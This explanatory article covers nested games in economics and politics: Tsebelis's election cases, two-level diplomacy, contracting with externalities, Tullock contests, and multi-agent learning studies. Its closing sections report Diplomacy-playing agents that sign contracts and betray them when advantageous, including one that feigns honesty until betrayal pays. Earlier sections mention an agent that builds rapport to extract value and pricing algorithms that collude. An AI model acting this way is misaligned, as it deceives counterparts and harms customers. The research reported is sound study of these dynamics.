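# Nested games: when cooperative exchanges between AIs and humans sit inside a competitive structure

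## What a nested game is and the terms it needs

A nested game is a game whose payoffs depend on or affect another game that the same players are in. The word "game" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and it covers trade, elections and war as well as chess. Someone who watches only one of the connected games can easily misread it. For example, two parties may deal honestly and both gain from it, even though the deal is part of a larger contest that somebody has to lose.

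Suppose three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell bottled drinks in the same town, and each serves 300 of the town's 900 regular buyers. Alder can make a bottle for 10 cents, while Birch pays an outside supplier 20 cents for the same bottle. Each firm has an AI agent that handles its purchasing and sales contracts, and the agents of Alder and Birch agree that Alder will supply Birch at 15 cents. The contract is fair to both firms, since neither agent lies and the firms split the gain of 10 cents a bottle evenly. Both firms use the money to lower their prices. As a result, a year later Alder and Birch serve 350 buyers each and Cedar serves 200, a third fewer than before.

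The inner game is the smaller interaction, here the bottle contract. The outer game is the larger contest, here the competition for 900 buyers, in which the firms use the results of the inner game.

Software already negotiates contracts of this sort. Revilla and Saenz's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (2025) describes how Walmart uses AI to settle replenishment terms, without human approval, with suppliers of frequently bought, low-margin goods. It also reports that at the shipping company Maersk, AI negotiates but a human expert approves the final agreement. Fair dealing may even be good tactics. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) covers an MIT-led study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which warm agents consistently did better than ruthless ones. Opponents routinely walked away from one agent built only to win. A high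 scorer named "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport first and then use whatever it learned to claim value, so building rapport was part of how it competed.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A player is anyone whose choices help decide the outcome. A strategy is a player's plan for choosing, and a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. A strategy is dominant if it gives the player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the other players do.

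The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, and the bottle contract can be turned into one. Alder could ship sound bottles or thin ones, and Birch could pay on time or make excuses. Keeping the terms is "cooperating" and cheating is "defecting". *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), a research agenda on the game theory of advanced AI agents, uses the payoffs below. Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

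| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch cooperates, Alder gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Birch defects, Alder gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore dominant for Alder, and the same is true for Birch, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Both firms would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3 instead of 1, but neither can bring it about alone.

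Going from 1, 1 to 3, 3 would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no such change is possible, whether or not the outcome is fair. The outcome 3, 3 is Pareto efficient, but so are the lopsided outcomes 0, 4 and 4, 0, because any move away from them makes the player who cheated worse off.

The payoffs in the four cells add up to 6, 4, 4 and 2, so the game is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, which economists also call constant-sum, the total is the same in every cell, and one player's gain is the others' loss. Whether that total is zero or 900 doesn't affect anyone's best choice. A game is positive-sum if the players can together end with more than they began with, as two willing traders do. It is negative-sum if playing uses up value, so that together they end with less. Two neighbours who sue each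 other over a hedge are in a negative-sum game because legal fees reduce what they have between them.

### Choices that look like mistakes

The term "nested games" comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, who wanted to explain why politicians sometimes make choices that look bad for them. In *Nested Games and Rationality*, the opening chapter of the book *Nested Games*, Tsebelis (1990) argues that these choices look bad because the observer is watching only one arena, which he calls the principal arena, while the politician is playing in several. Payoffs in the principal arena depend on what happens in the others, and a move that loses in one arena can be the best move overall.

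One of the chapter's cases is the Finnish presidential election of 1956, which a college of 300 electors decided in two rounds. The Communists had 56 votes and wanted the agrarian candidate, Urho Kekkonen. In the first round, only 14 of them voted for him. The other 42 voted for the Socialist, Karl-August Fagerholm, whom they intensely disliked. Fagerholm finished with 114 votes, Kekkonen with 102 and the conservative incumbent, Paasikivi, with 84, which eliminated Paasikivi. If the Communists had all voted for Kekkonen, he would have faced Paasikivi in the second round and lost. Instead he faced Fagerholm and won by 151 votes to 149.

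Looking one round ahead is enough to explain what the Communists did, without a second arena, so the Socialists are the better example of a nested game. They could have stopped Kekkonen by withdrawing Fagerholm, because Paasikivi would have beaten Kekkonen in the next round, but they didn't. Tsebelis's explanation is that the Socialist leaders were also playing a game inside their own party. They needed the loyalty of activists and voters, and would have had to explain to them why a candidate who was doing so well had dropped out. The Communist leaders did not have this problem, because Kekkonen was not their party's own candidate and party discipline was strict.

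Tsebelis also calls a game nested when a player can change its rules. If Alder persuaded the town to adopt a bottling standard that Cedar's machines could not meet, an observer who assumed the rules were fixed would miss Alder's best move.

To analyse play in several arenas, Tsebelis uses games with variable payoffs: the game in the principal arena keeps its shape on paper, but events elsewhere change the numbers. Suppose that Alder and Birch win buyers from Cedar only if both keep the bottle contract, and that the 50 extra buyers are worth 2 to each of them. The table becomes:

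| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cheating an honest partner now brings 4, while honesty brings 5, so defection is no longer dominant and mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, since neither agent wants to be the only honest one. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The rivalry with Cedar accounts for the whole change between the first table and the second; the agents are no more honest than before. The reward for cheating would have gone up instead if Alder had expected to win its new buyers mainly from Birch, because every sound bottle it delivered would then have strengthened a competitor.

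French elections are closer to this pattern than the Finnish one. France elects its deputies in two rounds, and within each bloc, left or right, the party that comes second in the first round is supposed to pass its voters to its partner for the runoff. The partners are allies against the other bloc but also compete with each other, and sometimes they let an ally lose. *Nested Games* (Tsebelis, 1988) treats the partners' payoffs as dependent on the higher-order game between the blocs, and predicts how well a bloc holds together from the relative sizes of the blocs and of the partners within them. The results of the 1978 election matched the prediction.

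That test matters because the approach is open to the objection that, with enough imagination, one can excuse any blunder by finding another arena. The French study names the arena beforehand and measures it in votes. The Finnish story is plausible, but it was reconstructed after the event and is much easier to fit to the facts. *No hard feelings?* (Willis and Indridason, 2025) extends the French work to elections from 1958 to 2012 and adds hypotheses about campaigning inside a bloc. A party that attacks its ally before the first round may not get the votes of the ally's supporters in the second.

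*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988), published in the same year as Tsebelis's article, describes international negotiation as a two-level game, a close relative of the nested game. A national leader sits at one table with foreign leaders and at another with domestic parties, ministries and interest groups, and a move that is sensible at one table may be foolish at the other. Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, the United States promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. In Putnam's account, each government contained a faction that already wanted the policy but could not have won without foreign pressure, so the concessions were less of a sacrifice than they appeared to the other governments.

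Putnam calls the set of agreements that the people at home would accept a "win-set". A small win-set gives a negotiator more bargaining power, because "I could never get it accepted at home" is then believable, but it also makes failure to reach a deal more likely. A small win-set can even lead an honest negotiator to break a promise. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, where a party reneges because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, where the negotiator meant to deliver but the people at home refused. The human expert who approves Maersk's contracts has the same role as the people at home. Putnam's two tables seat mostly different people, with the leader as the link between them, whereas in the bottle case Alder and Birch face each other in both games.

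### Repeated, multi-stage, team and mixed-motive games

Nesting divides a large problem into pieces while keeping track of how the pieces affect each other. It requires no new mathematics. In principle, one could write every player, arena and possible change of rules into a single game and solve that, but Tsebelis rejects this as impossible in practice. Several better-known ideas resemble nesting.

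In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times. The payoffs in each round stay the same, but the prospect of retaliation changes how the players behave. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the "grim trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the other side defects, then defects in every later round. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one round later is worth now. With the numbers in the first table, two grim-trigger players have no reason to cheat as long as the discount factor is at least one third. Alder and Birch might well renew their contract every month. Their game would then be both repeated and nested, and they would have two separate reasons to cooperate. If Cedar went bankrupt, only the reason that comes from repetition would remain.

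A multi-stage game is a series of games, possibly different ones, in which the players carry forward what they have learned. In the simplest textbook version, each player's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from the stages. Nested games are more tightly linked, because the result of one game changes how much the outcomes of another are worth.

Football and the video game Dota 2 also combine cooperation within a team with a zero-sum contest between teams. But the teams are fixed before play begins, so players don't have to decide whom to side with or worry that a teammate will change sides. Birch did have to choose a side, and could have bought its bottles from Cedar.

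"Mixed-motive" describes a single game. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Mixed Motive Settings* sorts games into fully cooperative ones, where what is good for one player is equally good for all, fully competitive ones, and mixed-motive ones, where interests partly overlap. Haggling over a bottle price is mixed-motive because both firms want a deal and each wants a better price. The label covers almost everything people do together, and it doesn't help much in predicting how a game will end. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two AI agents jointly provide a service that is only as good as its weaker half. Each agent cares about the quality of the service but gets a small bonus for supplying the lower-quality half. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 and has a reason to go just below the other, so the only equilibrium is 0 for both, even though their interests almost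 coincide.

### Which players the words refer to

Whether a game is "cooperative" or "zero-sum" can depend on which players are counted. The bottle contract is positive-sum if only Alder and Birch are counted. If all three firms are counted and the result is measured in buyers, it is zero-sum, because Alder and Birch gain 50 each and the third firm loses 100. If the buyers are counted too, the total probably rises again, because they now pay less for their drinks. Each of these counts is correct. Cooperation can also harm the buyers. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that when the pricing algorithms of competing firms learn to cooperate, the result is collusion, and customers pay more.

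Exactly zero-sum games are rare among randomly generated games. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, generated 1,000 two-player games with random payoffs and found that very few came close to a constant total. Outer games, however, are not random, and their players may compete for something limited. Only one person can win a presidency, and sellers in a town with 900 buyers have at most 900 to share this year.

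Every outcome of a zero-sum game is Pareto efficient for the whole group of players, because the total payoff is fixed and nobody can gain without someone else losing. So no agreement made inside the game can benefit everyone in it, however fair its terms. But a smaller group can still gain, as Hughes and colleagues note. If the bottle contract changes the three firms' payoffs in the outer game from 0, 0, 0 to 2, 2, −4, it is a Pareto improvement for Alder and Birch considered alone. This cannot happen with only two players, because the only smaller group is a single player, and each can play the strategy with the best guaranteed result against any opponent. With a third player, two players can gain by cooperating, and either can then betray the other.

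## How deals that help every pair can leave the group no better off

Cedar lost 100 buyers because of a contract it did not sign and could not stop. If Cedar later makes similar deals with Alder and Birch, each deal may help the two firms that make it, yet all three may end up where they started. This can happen because a deal harms someone outside it, because rewards depend on rank or share, or because the players spend their gains on competing with each other. Often more than one of these causes is present.

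### Harm to people outside the deal

An externality is an effect of a deal on someone outside it. The newsletter post *"Zero Sum," Framing Games, and Pareto* gives the example of homeowners' associations that restrict their members' freedom to sell land to developers. The members' houses keep their value because no apartment block goes up next door, but people looking for somewhere to live are worse off.

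Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, built a general model of such deals. One party, the "principal", offers a separate contract to each of several "agents", and each agent's payoff depends on what the others sign as well as on its own contract. In one application, a monopolist asks buyers to promise not to buy from rivals. A potential rival will stay out of the market if too many buyers have promised.

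Suppose three buyers would each save 10 if a rival entered the market and forced the price down. The monopolist earns 7 from each buyer who can't turn to a rival, and the rival needs at least two buyers who haven't signed to cover its costs. If a buyer expects the other two to sign, that buyer gains nothing by refusing, because the rival will stay away either way. The buyer will therefore sign for a penny. If all three buyers expect the others to sign, they all do. The monopolist then makes almost 21, and the buyers together are almost 30 worse off than if they had all refused.

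If the buyers talk, they can agree to refuse. But the monopolist can then offer two of them slightly more than 10 each, which is more than they could save by refusing, and offer the third nothing. The monopolist pays a little over 20 and still collects 21, while the third buyer loses 10. Segal's general result also holds when the agents choose the equilibrium they like best.

That result follows because the principal can charge each agent the difference between what it gets by signing and what it would get by refusing while everyone else signs. The principal's profit is therefore the parties' total surplus minus the sum of the agents' refusal payoffs. If contracts don't affect those who refuse, that sum is constant, and the principal does best by maximizing the total surplus. If each contract makes refusal less attractive for the remaining agents, the principal gains by signing more contracts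 than would maximize the total surplus. Segal proves this for cases where the total surplus depends only on the total amount traded. The same reasoning predicts too little trade when contracts help agents who refuse.

Secret offers can make the group worse off even when refusal payoffs are constant. In another of Segal's examples, with the numbers scaled up to be round, a supplier sells to two competing shops. The only cost is what the shops pay the supplier, and the retail price is 80 minus the total quantity. The three firms together earn the most with 40 units, when each shop sells 20 at a price of 40 and takes in 800. But once the first shop has bought its 20 units, the supplier and the second shop can secretly raise the second order to 30. The price then falls to 30, so the second shop takes in 900 and the first only 600. The supplier and the second shop gain 100 between them, and the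 first shop loses 200. A first shop that expects this will not pay 800 for its stock.

Shoppers, however, now pay 30 instead of 40. Segal calls an outcome inefficient when the contracting parties fail to maximise their own total payoff, and notes that the term is not a moral judgement if the contracts also affect consumers.

Sometimes the harm to outsiders is so large that the owner of a good can earn more by not selling it. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) opens with Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Several countries wanted such weapons or the material in them. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that someone else would get them. Ukraine agreed to disarm, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid, $350 million for dismantling the weapons and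 $200 million more from President Clinton. Russia was believed to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt.

In the model, each potential buyer values the good and suffers some harm if another buyer gets it. Suppose three buyers each value the good at 10 and would lose 8 if either of the others had it. In an ordinary auction, each would bid up to 18, with 10 to own the good and 8 to keep it from a rival. The sale would create 10 of value for the seller and winner together, and impose 16 of harm on the other two buyers. But the seller can make 24 by charging each buyer 8 not to sell the good to anyone, and threatening to sell it to a rival of any buyer who doesn't pay. Nobody gets the good, which is the efficient outcome, though each buyer is 8 poorer than if the seller had never had anything to sell.

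Ukraine's case illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because the country had other reasons to disarm. These included the cost of maintaining its arsenal, which one estimate put at more than $5 billion a year.

### Rewards for rank or share

Suppose three students compete for one scholarship and every pair of them swaps notes. All three know more than before, but their ranking may well be the same, and there is still only one scholarship. If just two of them had swapped notes, the third would have fallen behind. In the monopolist's case, the harm came from a particular promise that a court could strike out, but the students' deal has no objectionable term to remove. It harms the third student only because the committee compares them, and even a deal to share a better desk lamp would have some of the same effect. A government that judges trade by its gains relative to a rival state is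 in a similar position.

Rank also affects prices. Jehiel and colleagues apply their model to markets where the top performer takes most of the income. A team that hires a star pays partly for the star's work and partly to keep the star away from a competitor. When every team bids this way, much of the money is spent on avoiding losses that only another team could cause.

The students at least keep what they learned. If effort only improves a person's place in the ranking, it is wasted for the group as a whole, and making it easier can lead people to put in more of it.

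### Spending on a fixed prize

A contest is a game in which players spend effort to win a larger share of a prize. The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Each player chooses how much effort to spend and can't recover it, whatever the outcome. The player's share of the prize is its effort divided by everyone's total effort. If the prize can't be divided, that fraction is the player's chance of winning it. The two cases are equivalent for players who care only about their average payoff.

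Suppose a prize is worth 90 and effort costs 1 per unit. If nobody else made any effort, a player could win the whole prize with a single unit. The others therefore compete too, and each unit one player adds reduces the value of the others' effort. In equilibrium, two equal players together spend 45 on the prize, three spend 60, ten spend 81 and a hundred spend just over 89. Economists call this rent dissipation. A "rent" is a prize that exists whether or not anyone competes for it, and the competitors waste most of it trying to get it. Cornes and Hartley (2001) show that in large contests spending approaches the full value of the prize even if the contestants differ, provided that extra effort brings diminishing returns and the first unit of effort is not infinitely productive.

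Spending can even threaten to exceed the prize. *Crowding-out in Productive and Redistributive Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2006) uses Tullock's more general formula, which raises each player's effort to a power *r* before working out the shares. A higher *r* gives a greater advantage to whoever spends slightly more. With three players and an *r* of 1.5, total spending equals the prize. If *r* is any higher, the players would lose on average if they all took part, so it is rational to stay out. But if everybody stays out, anyone who enters can win the prize by spending almost nothing. This is known as Tullock's paradox.

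### Three deals, worked through

Three players, A, B and C, compete for a prize of 90 under the simple rule, with *r* equal to 1. Write *x* for a player's effort, *c* for what each unit of effort costs that player, and *X* for the total effort of all three. The player's payoff is

90*x*/*X* − *cx*.

One more unit of effort increases the first term by 90(*X* − *x*)/*X*². The player keeps adding effort until this equals *c*. Writing *p* for the player's share, *x*/*X*, the condition becomes

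1 − *p* = *cX*/90.

Adding up this equation for the three players gives 2 on the left, because the three shares sum to 1. Total effort is therefore 180 divided by the sum of the three costs. Putting that back into the condition gives each player's share:

*p* = 1 − 2*c*/(sum of the three costs).

The player's payoff is then 90*p*². At the start all costs are 1, so each player spends 20 to get a third of the prize, worth 30, and is left with 10.

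Now the players make deals in pairs, and each deal halves both parties' costs. They might share a technology or a list of contacts, for example. Dollinger (2024), in *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests*, makes the same assumption for partnerships of two. He mentions the weapons that Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged in the Second World War, and the campaign networks that French left-wing parties pooled in 2022. A and B make the first deal, B and C the second, and A and C the third.

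| | Costs of A, B, C | Total effort | Total spending | Payoffs of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | 60 | 60 | 10, 10, 10 |
| After A and B deal | ½, ½, 1 | 90 | 45 | 22.5, 22.5, 0 |
| After B and C deal | ½, ¼, ½ | 144 | 50.4 | 3.6, 32.4, 3.6 |
| After A and C deal | ¼, ¼, ¼ | 240 | 60 | 10, 10, 10 |

Both parties gain from every deal, and the third player loses. A and B gain 12.5 each from the first deal, which pushes C out of the contest and leaves it 10 worse off. B and C then make a deal that gains B another 9.9 and C 3.6, while A loses 18.9. Finally, A and C gain 6.4 each from their deal, and B loses 22.4. Each time, the third player's loss differs from the partners' combined gain only by the change in total spending. Over the whole sequence, the partners' gains and the third players' losses both come to 51.3.

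No player could have avoided this by refusing to deal, because a player who refuses while the other two go ahead ends with nothing. No pair wants to cancel its deal afterwards either, since cancelling the last one would take A and C back to 3.6. If each deal had cost each party 1 in legal fees, all three deals would still have been worth making, but everyone would have ended with 8 instead of 10. The outer game would then have been negative-sum, even though every inner game was positive-sum for the pair that played it.

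Other models produce parts of the same pattern. Lee and Jindapon (2024) study a Tullock contest for an innovation in which one firm can license its better technology to its competitors, and find that some group of firms always agrees on a licence. Marinucci and Vergote (2009), in *Endogenous network formation in patent contests*, and Grandjean, Tellone and Vergote (2017), in *Endogenous network formation in a Tullock contest*, both treat partnerships between rivals as a possible barrier to entry, which parallels C's exit after the first deal. Grandjean and colleagues add that excluding a competitor can increase the total payoff, because less is wasted when fewer compete. Here, the first deal raises the total payoff from 30 to 45 but leaves C worse off.

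Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez (2001), in *R&D Networks*, study firms that share research and then compete in a market. When rivalry is strong, the network in which every pair collaborates is stable, but the firms would do better collectively with fewer links. This result is fragile. *Industry profit maximizing R and D networks* extends the model to partners who pass on only part of what they learn, and finds that in an industry with few firms, even a small loss of this kind removes the excess links. The exact return to 10, 10, 10 is fragile too, because it requires equal players, deals that help both partners equally, and Tullock's rule, under which success depends on the ratio between the players' efforts. The economist Hirshleifer described a second main family of contests, in which success depends on the difference between efforts, and the arithmetic there is different.

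### What the extra effort does to everyone else

The three players together spend 60 at the end, just as they did at the start, but the money now buys four times as much effort. They gain nothing from the additional 180 units, though other people might, depending on what the effort consists of.

If A, B and C are drug companies and their effort is research, patients may get a better treatment or get it sooner. If the effort is advertising that cancels out, the extra 180 units make little difference. If it is weapons or smear campaigns, bystanders are worse off. If each unit of effort is worth 0.1 to people outside the contest, the three deals have created 18 of value, more than half of what the players themselves end up with. If each unit does 0.1 of harm instead, the deals have destroyed 18. The players' own total hasn't changed, so whether the deals were good or bad overall depends only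 on their effect on outsiders. Reading the contracts alone wouldn't reveal that effect, because the deals are three honest exchanges of technology in either case.

Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues similarly distinguish productive rent-seeking, where the competitors' spending helps discover or create something, from redistributive rent-seeking, where it only determines who gets what already exists. Races for patents and scientific findings can be productive. *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, lists contests over monopoly and regulation among those that produce nothing of value to society.

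Productive contests have a drawback of their own, because the prize goes undiscovered if nobody enters. In the model of Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues, entering requires a minimum outlay, so strong competitors enter only part of the time. When a contest merely redistributes an existing prize, this reduces the money wasted. In a productive contest, the expected loss from nobody entering exactly offsets that saving.

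Deals between rivals do not always increase effort. The working paper *R&D Networks* (2000) finds that when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each firm does less research of its own the more it collaborates. A deal that saves rivals from duplicating each other's work can benefit everybody, but if the research they skip would have had wider uses, people outside the industry lose some of those uses.

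### Why not bargain all together?

The players in the worked example could do much better than 10 each. If all three agreed to make no effort and split the prize, each would have 30. Even after the first two deals, they could still improve on 10. A deal between A and C would gain them only 6.4 each, while B would lose 22.4. B could pay each of them 10 not to make the deal, leaving A with 13.6, B with 12.4 and C with 13.6. This is the Coasean objection, after the economist Ronald Coase: if everyone affected by a deal can bargain at no cost, they will claim any available gain, and so bargain away the harm to outsiders.

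Theory supports this. The inefficiency in Segal's model disappears if the principal can make each contract depend on all the agents' replies. In Gomes's *Multilateral contracting with externalities*, the parties write and renegotiate contracts over time, and there are no delays when an agreement among all of them is efficient. When such an agreement is inefficient, waste can persist even as the obstacles to bargaining become negligible. In practice, Ukraine did eventually take money from the parties that feared its missiles.

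But the agreement has to include everyone it affects. A pact among three drug companies to do no research would bring each of them 30 and leave their patients with nothing, so the patients would have to be included too, and there may be thousands of them. The efficient contract makes every agent pivotal, so that anyone who refuses changes the arrangement in a way that hurts them. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of failing to answer, perhaps because a letter gets lost, then with three agents all the answers arrive 97 percent of the time. With 1,000 agents, they all arrive about once in 23,000 attempts. A usable agreement must therefore tolerate some missing answers, and then an agent can refuse without changing much. Segal proves that the inefficiency returns as the number of agents grows, unless the chance of a failure shrinks fast enough.

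When a party can safely refuse a deal, it can also gain by refusing and letting others pay. Both the United States and Russia benefited from a disarmed Ukraine, and each would have preferred the other to pay for it. In the model of Jehiel and colleagues, the seller overcomes this problem by threatening to hand the weapon to whichever rival a buyer who refuses to pay fears most. Under Segal's efficient contract, the principal likewise threatens anyone who refuses with the harshest available punishment. Such bargains can be efficient, but they depend on threats that the seller or principal might not want to carry out.

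B's offer to A and C has a different weakness. B needs only one of them to refuse the last deal, so it could pay A 12 and C nothing. A would then end up with 15.6, B with 20.4 and C with 3.6. A and B both prefer this to 10, and C can't outbid B for A's cooperation. B's offer, meant to bargain away the harm from one bilateral deal, would become another bilateral deal at C's expense.

Private information can lead to a harmful sale even when the seller deals with everybody at once. Jehiel and colleagues consider buyers of a weapon who alone know how much harm they would do to others. The seller cannot learn this by asking, because the harm does not affect what the buyers would pay, so the seller has to go by the average. In one example with two buyers, each buyer's valuation of the weapon and the harm that buyer would cause can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller's most profitable plan is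 to sell to the buyer with the higher valuation, if that valuation is at least 0.75. A buyer who values the weapon at 0.8 and would cause harm of 0.95 will get it if the other buyer values it at less than 0.8.

Finally, someone has to enforce the bargain. If A, B and C agree to make no effort, any one of them can break the agreement and take the whole 90 with a single unit of effort. A could also accept B's 12 and then deal with C anyway. Jehiel and colleagues find it hard to imagine a credible agreement in which the United States pays potential buyers of nuclear material not to buy it.

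Where no court can help, the partners may be able to punish a cheat by withdrawing what they share. Dollinger studies whether this can hold together a grand alliance, which includes every contestant and so ends the contest. No alliance lasts without shared technology, but with it, the threat of exclusion is enough to keep the grand alliance together if each unit of effort is harder than the last. If every unit is equally hard, as in the worked example, the threat fails because many members of an alliance make no effort and so do not care how hard it would be.

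## Alliances between learning agents in games that only some can win

An alliance of every contestant is hard to hold together, and in a zero-sum game it is also pointless, because nobody is left outside to win from. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), William Riker concluded that when a zero-sum game has three or more rational players who know everything relevant and can pay one another, they form coalitions just large enough to win. The reason for this "size principle" is that any further member would want a share of the winnings without adding to them.

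In a hypothetical parliament of 100 seats, five parties hold 40, 26, 25, 5 and 4. Any two of the three large parties have a majority. If partners divide power in proportion to their seats, the 26-seat party gets 39 percent of it by governing with the largest party, but 51 percent by governing with the 25-seat party. The 25-seat party would get 38 percent with the largest party and 49 percent with the 26-seat party. The 26-seat and 25-seat parties therefore choose each other, and the largest goes into opposition.

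Later political scientists doubted that coalitions stay so small. Eric Browne pointed out that leaders who can't count on all their members' votes will want extra votes. Kenneth Shepsle argued that whatever pushes coalitions towards the minimum size can't keep them there. In the example, the 40-seat party could offer the 25-seat party 55 percent of the power and still do better than in opposition.

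### When an alliance is a dilemma

The size principle predicts which alliance will form, but not whether its members will trust each other enough to form it. An alliance dilemma is a zero-sum game of three or more players in which two would gain by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other. To test for one, Hughes and colleagues fix the strategies of all the other players and look at the two-player game that remains. Call the payoffs in that game *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for betraying a partner who cooperates, and *S* for being the partner betrayed. The two players face a dilemma if

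- *R* is greater than both *P* and *S*, and
- *T* is greater than *R* (greed), or *P* is greater than *S* (fear), or both.

The dilemma is strict if 2*R* is also greater than *T* + *S*, so that taking turns at betrayal would give the players a lower total payoff than steady cooperation.

The fear that a partner won't cooperate can be enough to prevent an alliance. In the game Matching, A, B and C each choose heads or tails. If one player differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get ½ each. If all three match, each gets ⅓. Suppose C always plays heads. A and B could both play tails and get ½ each, but if only A plays tails, A gets nothing. Playing heads is never worse for A, and it is better if B also plays heads. Hughes and colleagues found that learning agents in this position ended up playing heads with C, for ⅓ each, unless they started out cooperating fully.

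Greed did more damage. In Odd One Out, the player who differs from the other two takes the whole payoff of 1. If C always plays heads, A and B do best as a pair when each plays heads three quarters of the time, averaging ⅜ each. But each gets the most by being the only one to play tails. The learning agents drifted towards both always playing tails, so C, which learned nothing, became the odd one out and took the whole payoff.

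To see how common alliance dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games in which each player has two actions and the total payoff is constant. They found a dilemma in 54 percent of the games, and 12 percent of those were strict. They tried 11 strategies for the third player in each game and counted the game if any of them put the other two in a dilemma. The 54 percent is therefore the share of games in which a third player who sticks to one strategy could create a dilemma, and players would face one less often.

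### Trading chips

Gifting is a longer game with the same trap. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one chip of their own colour to another player or discard it. After 15 turns, players have only the chips that others gave them. Whoever has the most wins a payoff of 1, and tied winners share it.

If everyone throws their chips away, all three players draw and get ⅓ each. If A and B give each other one chip, they draw and get ½ each, and C gets nothing. But if A gives and B doesn't, B wins the whole payoff.

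Hughes and colleagues trained three agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and comes to favour those that bring reward. The agents, each learning independently, gave away some chips at first, but gifting soon fell to zero and every game ended in a three-way draw. The researchers then replaced one agent with a program that copied whatever the first agent did. The first agent learned to give, and the two shared the win. The learners could benefit from a partner that reliably reciprocated, but failed to become such partners for one another.

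Contracts solved this problem. On each turn, a player could name a partner, an action for that partner and an action of their own. If two players proposed the same deal, the software forced both to carry it out.

| Who can sign binding contracts | Chips exchanged | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 |
| A and B | Some | ½, ½, 0 | 1 |
| All three | Many | Unsettled, ⅓ on average | 1 |

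When only A and B could sign, they learned to exchange chips and C ended with nothing. When all three could sign, they competed to be in the winning pair, and their payoffs swung up and down during training. They signed more and more contracts and threw away fewer chips. In 50 test games, players who signed more contracts also collected more chips, so each had good reason to keep signing. But the payoffs still added up to 1, so the average player got no more than without contracts. The three cost-cutting deals between A, B and C in the contest for a prize of 90 had the same result.

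Hughes and colleagues also tried contracts that an agent could break. An agent that signed had six time steps to do what it had promised, and otherwise received a penalty of 1, equal to the value of the whole game. Untrained agents act more or less at random, so they often broke their contracts, received the penalty and learned not to sign. The researchers had to push them into random contracts during training until they learned to keep some. The agents then signed contracts to throw chips away, and only later discovered contracts to exchange them. They eventually formed winning pairs, but they gave fewer chips than under forced contracts, probably because they did not always keep their contracts.

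The paper compares the flow of chips, which is zero without contracts and rises once agents can sign them, to gross domestic product, but warns against taking the comparison too seriously. Counting only the chips that change hands can mislead, because the count rises even though the total payoff stays at 1 and, in the version with two signers, C loses everything. In ordinary markets, more trade usually means that someone is better off, because people want most goods for their own sake, whereas a chip in Gifting is useful only for beating the other players.

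### Breaking contracts in Diplomacy

These results date from 2020 and come from small neural networks playing one very simple game. Hughes and colleagues left open how agents might come to keep contracts if nobody imposed a way of enforcing them. Two of the team, Tom Eccles and Yoram Bachrach, later worked on a study of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and a player wins by holding a majority. Each turn, the players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. One player's army can support another's attack, so allies have a large advantage, but no promise is binding.

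Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, gave Diplomacy agents a simple formal language for contracts. In one version, two agents could agree not to attack each other on the next turn, and in another they could agree on the exact moves both would make. The agents simulated how the game might continue under different contracts and looked for ones that benefited both sides. When the software enforced the contracts, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents with the same tactical skill that could not.

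The researchers then removed the enforcement and added "deviators", which signed contracts and broke them whenever that looked advantageous. The more calculating deviators worked out their best move by assuming their partners would keep the contracts, and won two to three times as often as the honest agents.

One defence was to stop dealing with any agent that had broken a contract. This reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. A stronger defence was to punish deviators by choosing moves that gave equal weight to raising one's own chance of winning and lowering theirs. When most players did this, constantly breaking contracts became a losing strategy.

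Finally, the researchers let a deviator learn when to cheat against six sanctioning agents. It behaved exactly like an honest agent until a betrayal would gain enough and the others were too weak to retaliate. Under the peace contracts, the threat of punishment made cheating rare, and the deviator kept 99.8 percent of its agreements. In the games where it did cheat, it waited on average until turn 82 of 101, and it won 53 percent of them, partly because it chose moments when its opponents were already weak. Cheating still gave it a small advantage, but over all games it won only 1.7 percent more often than the sanctioning agents.

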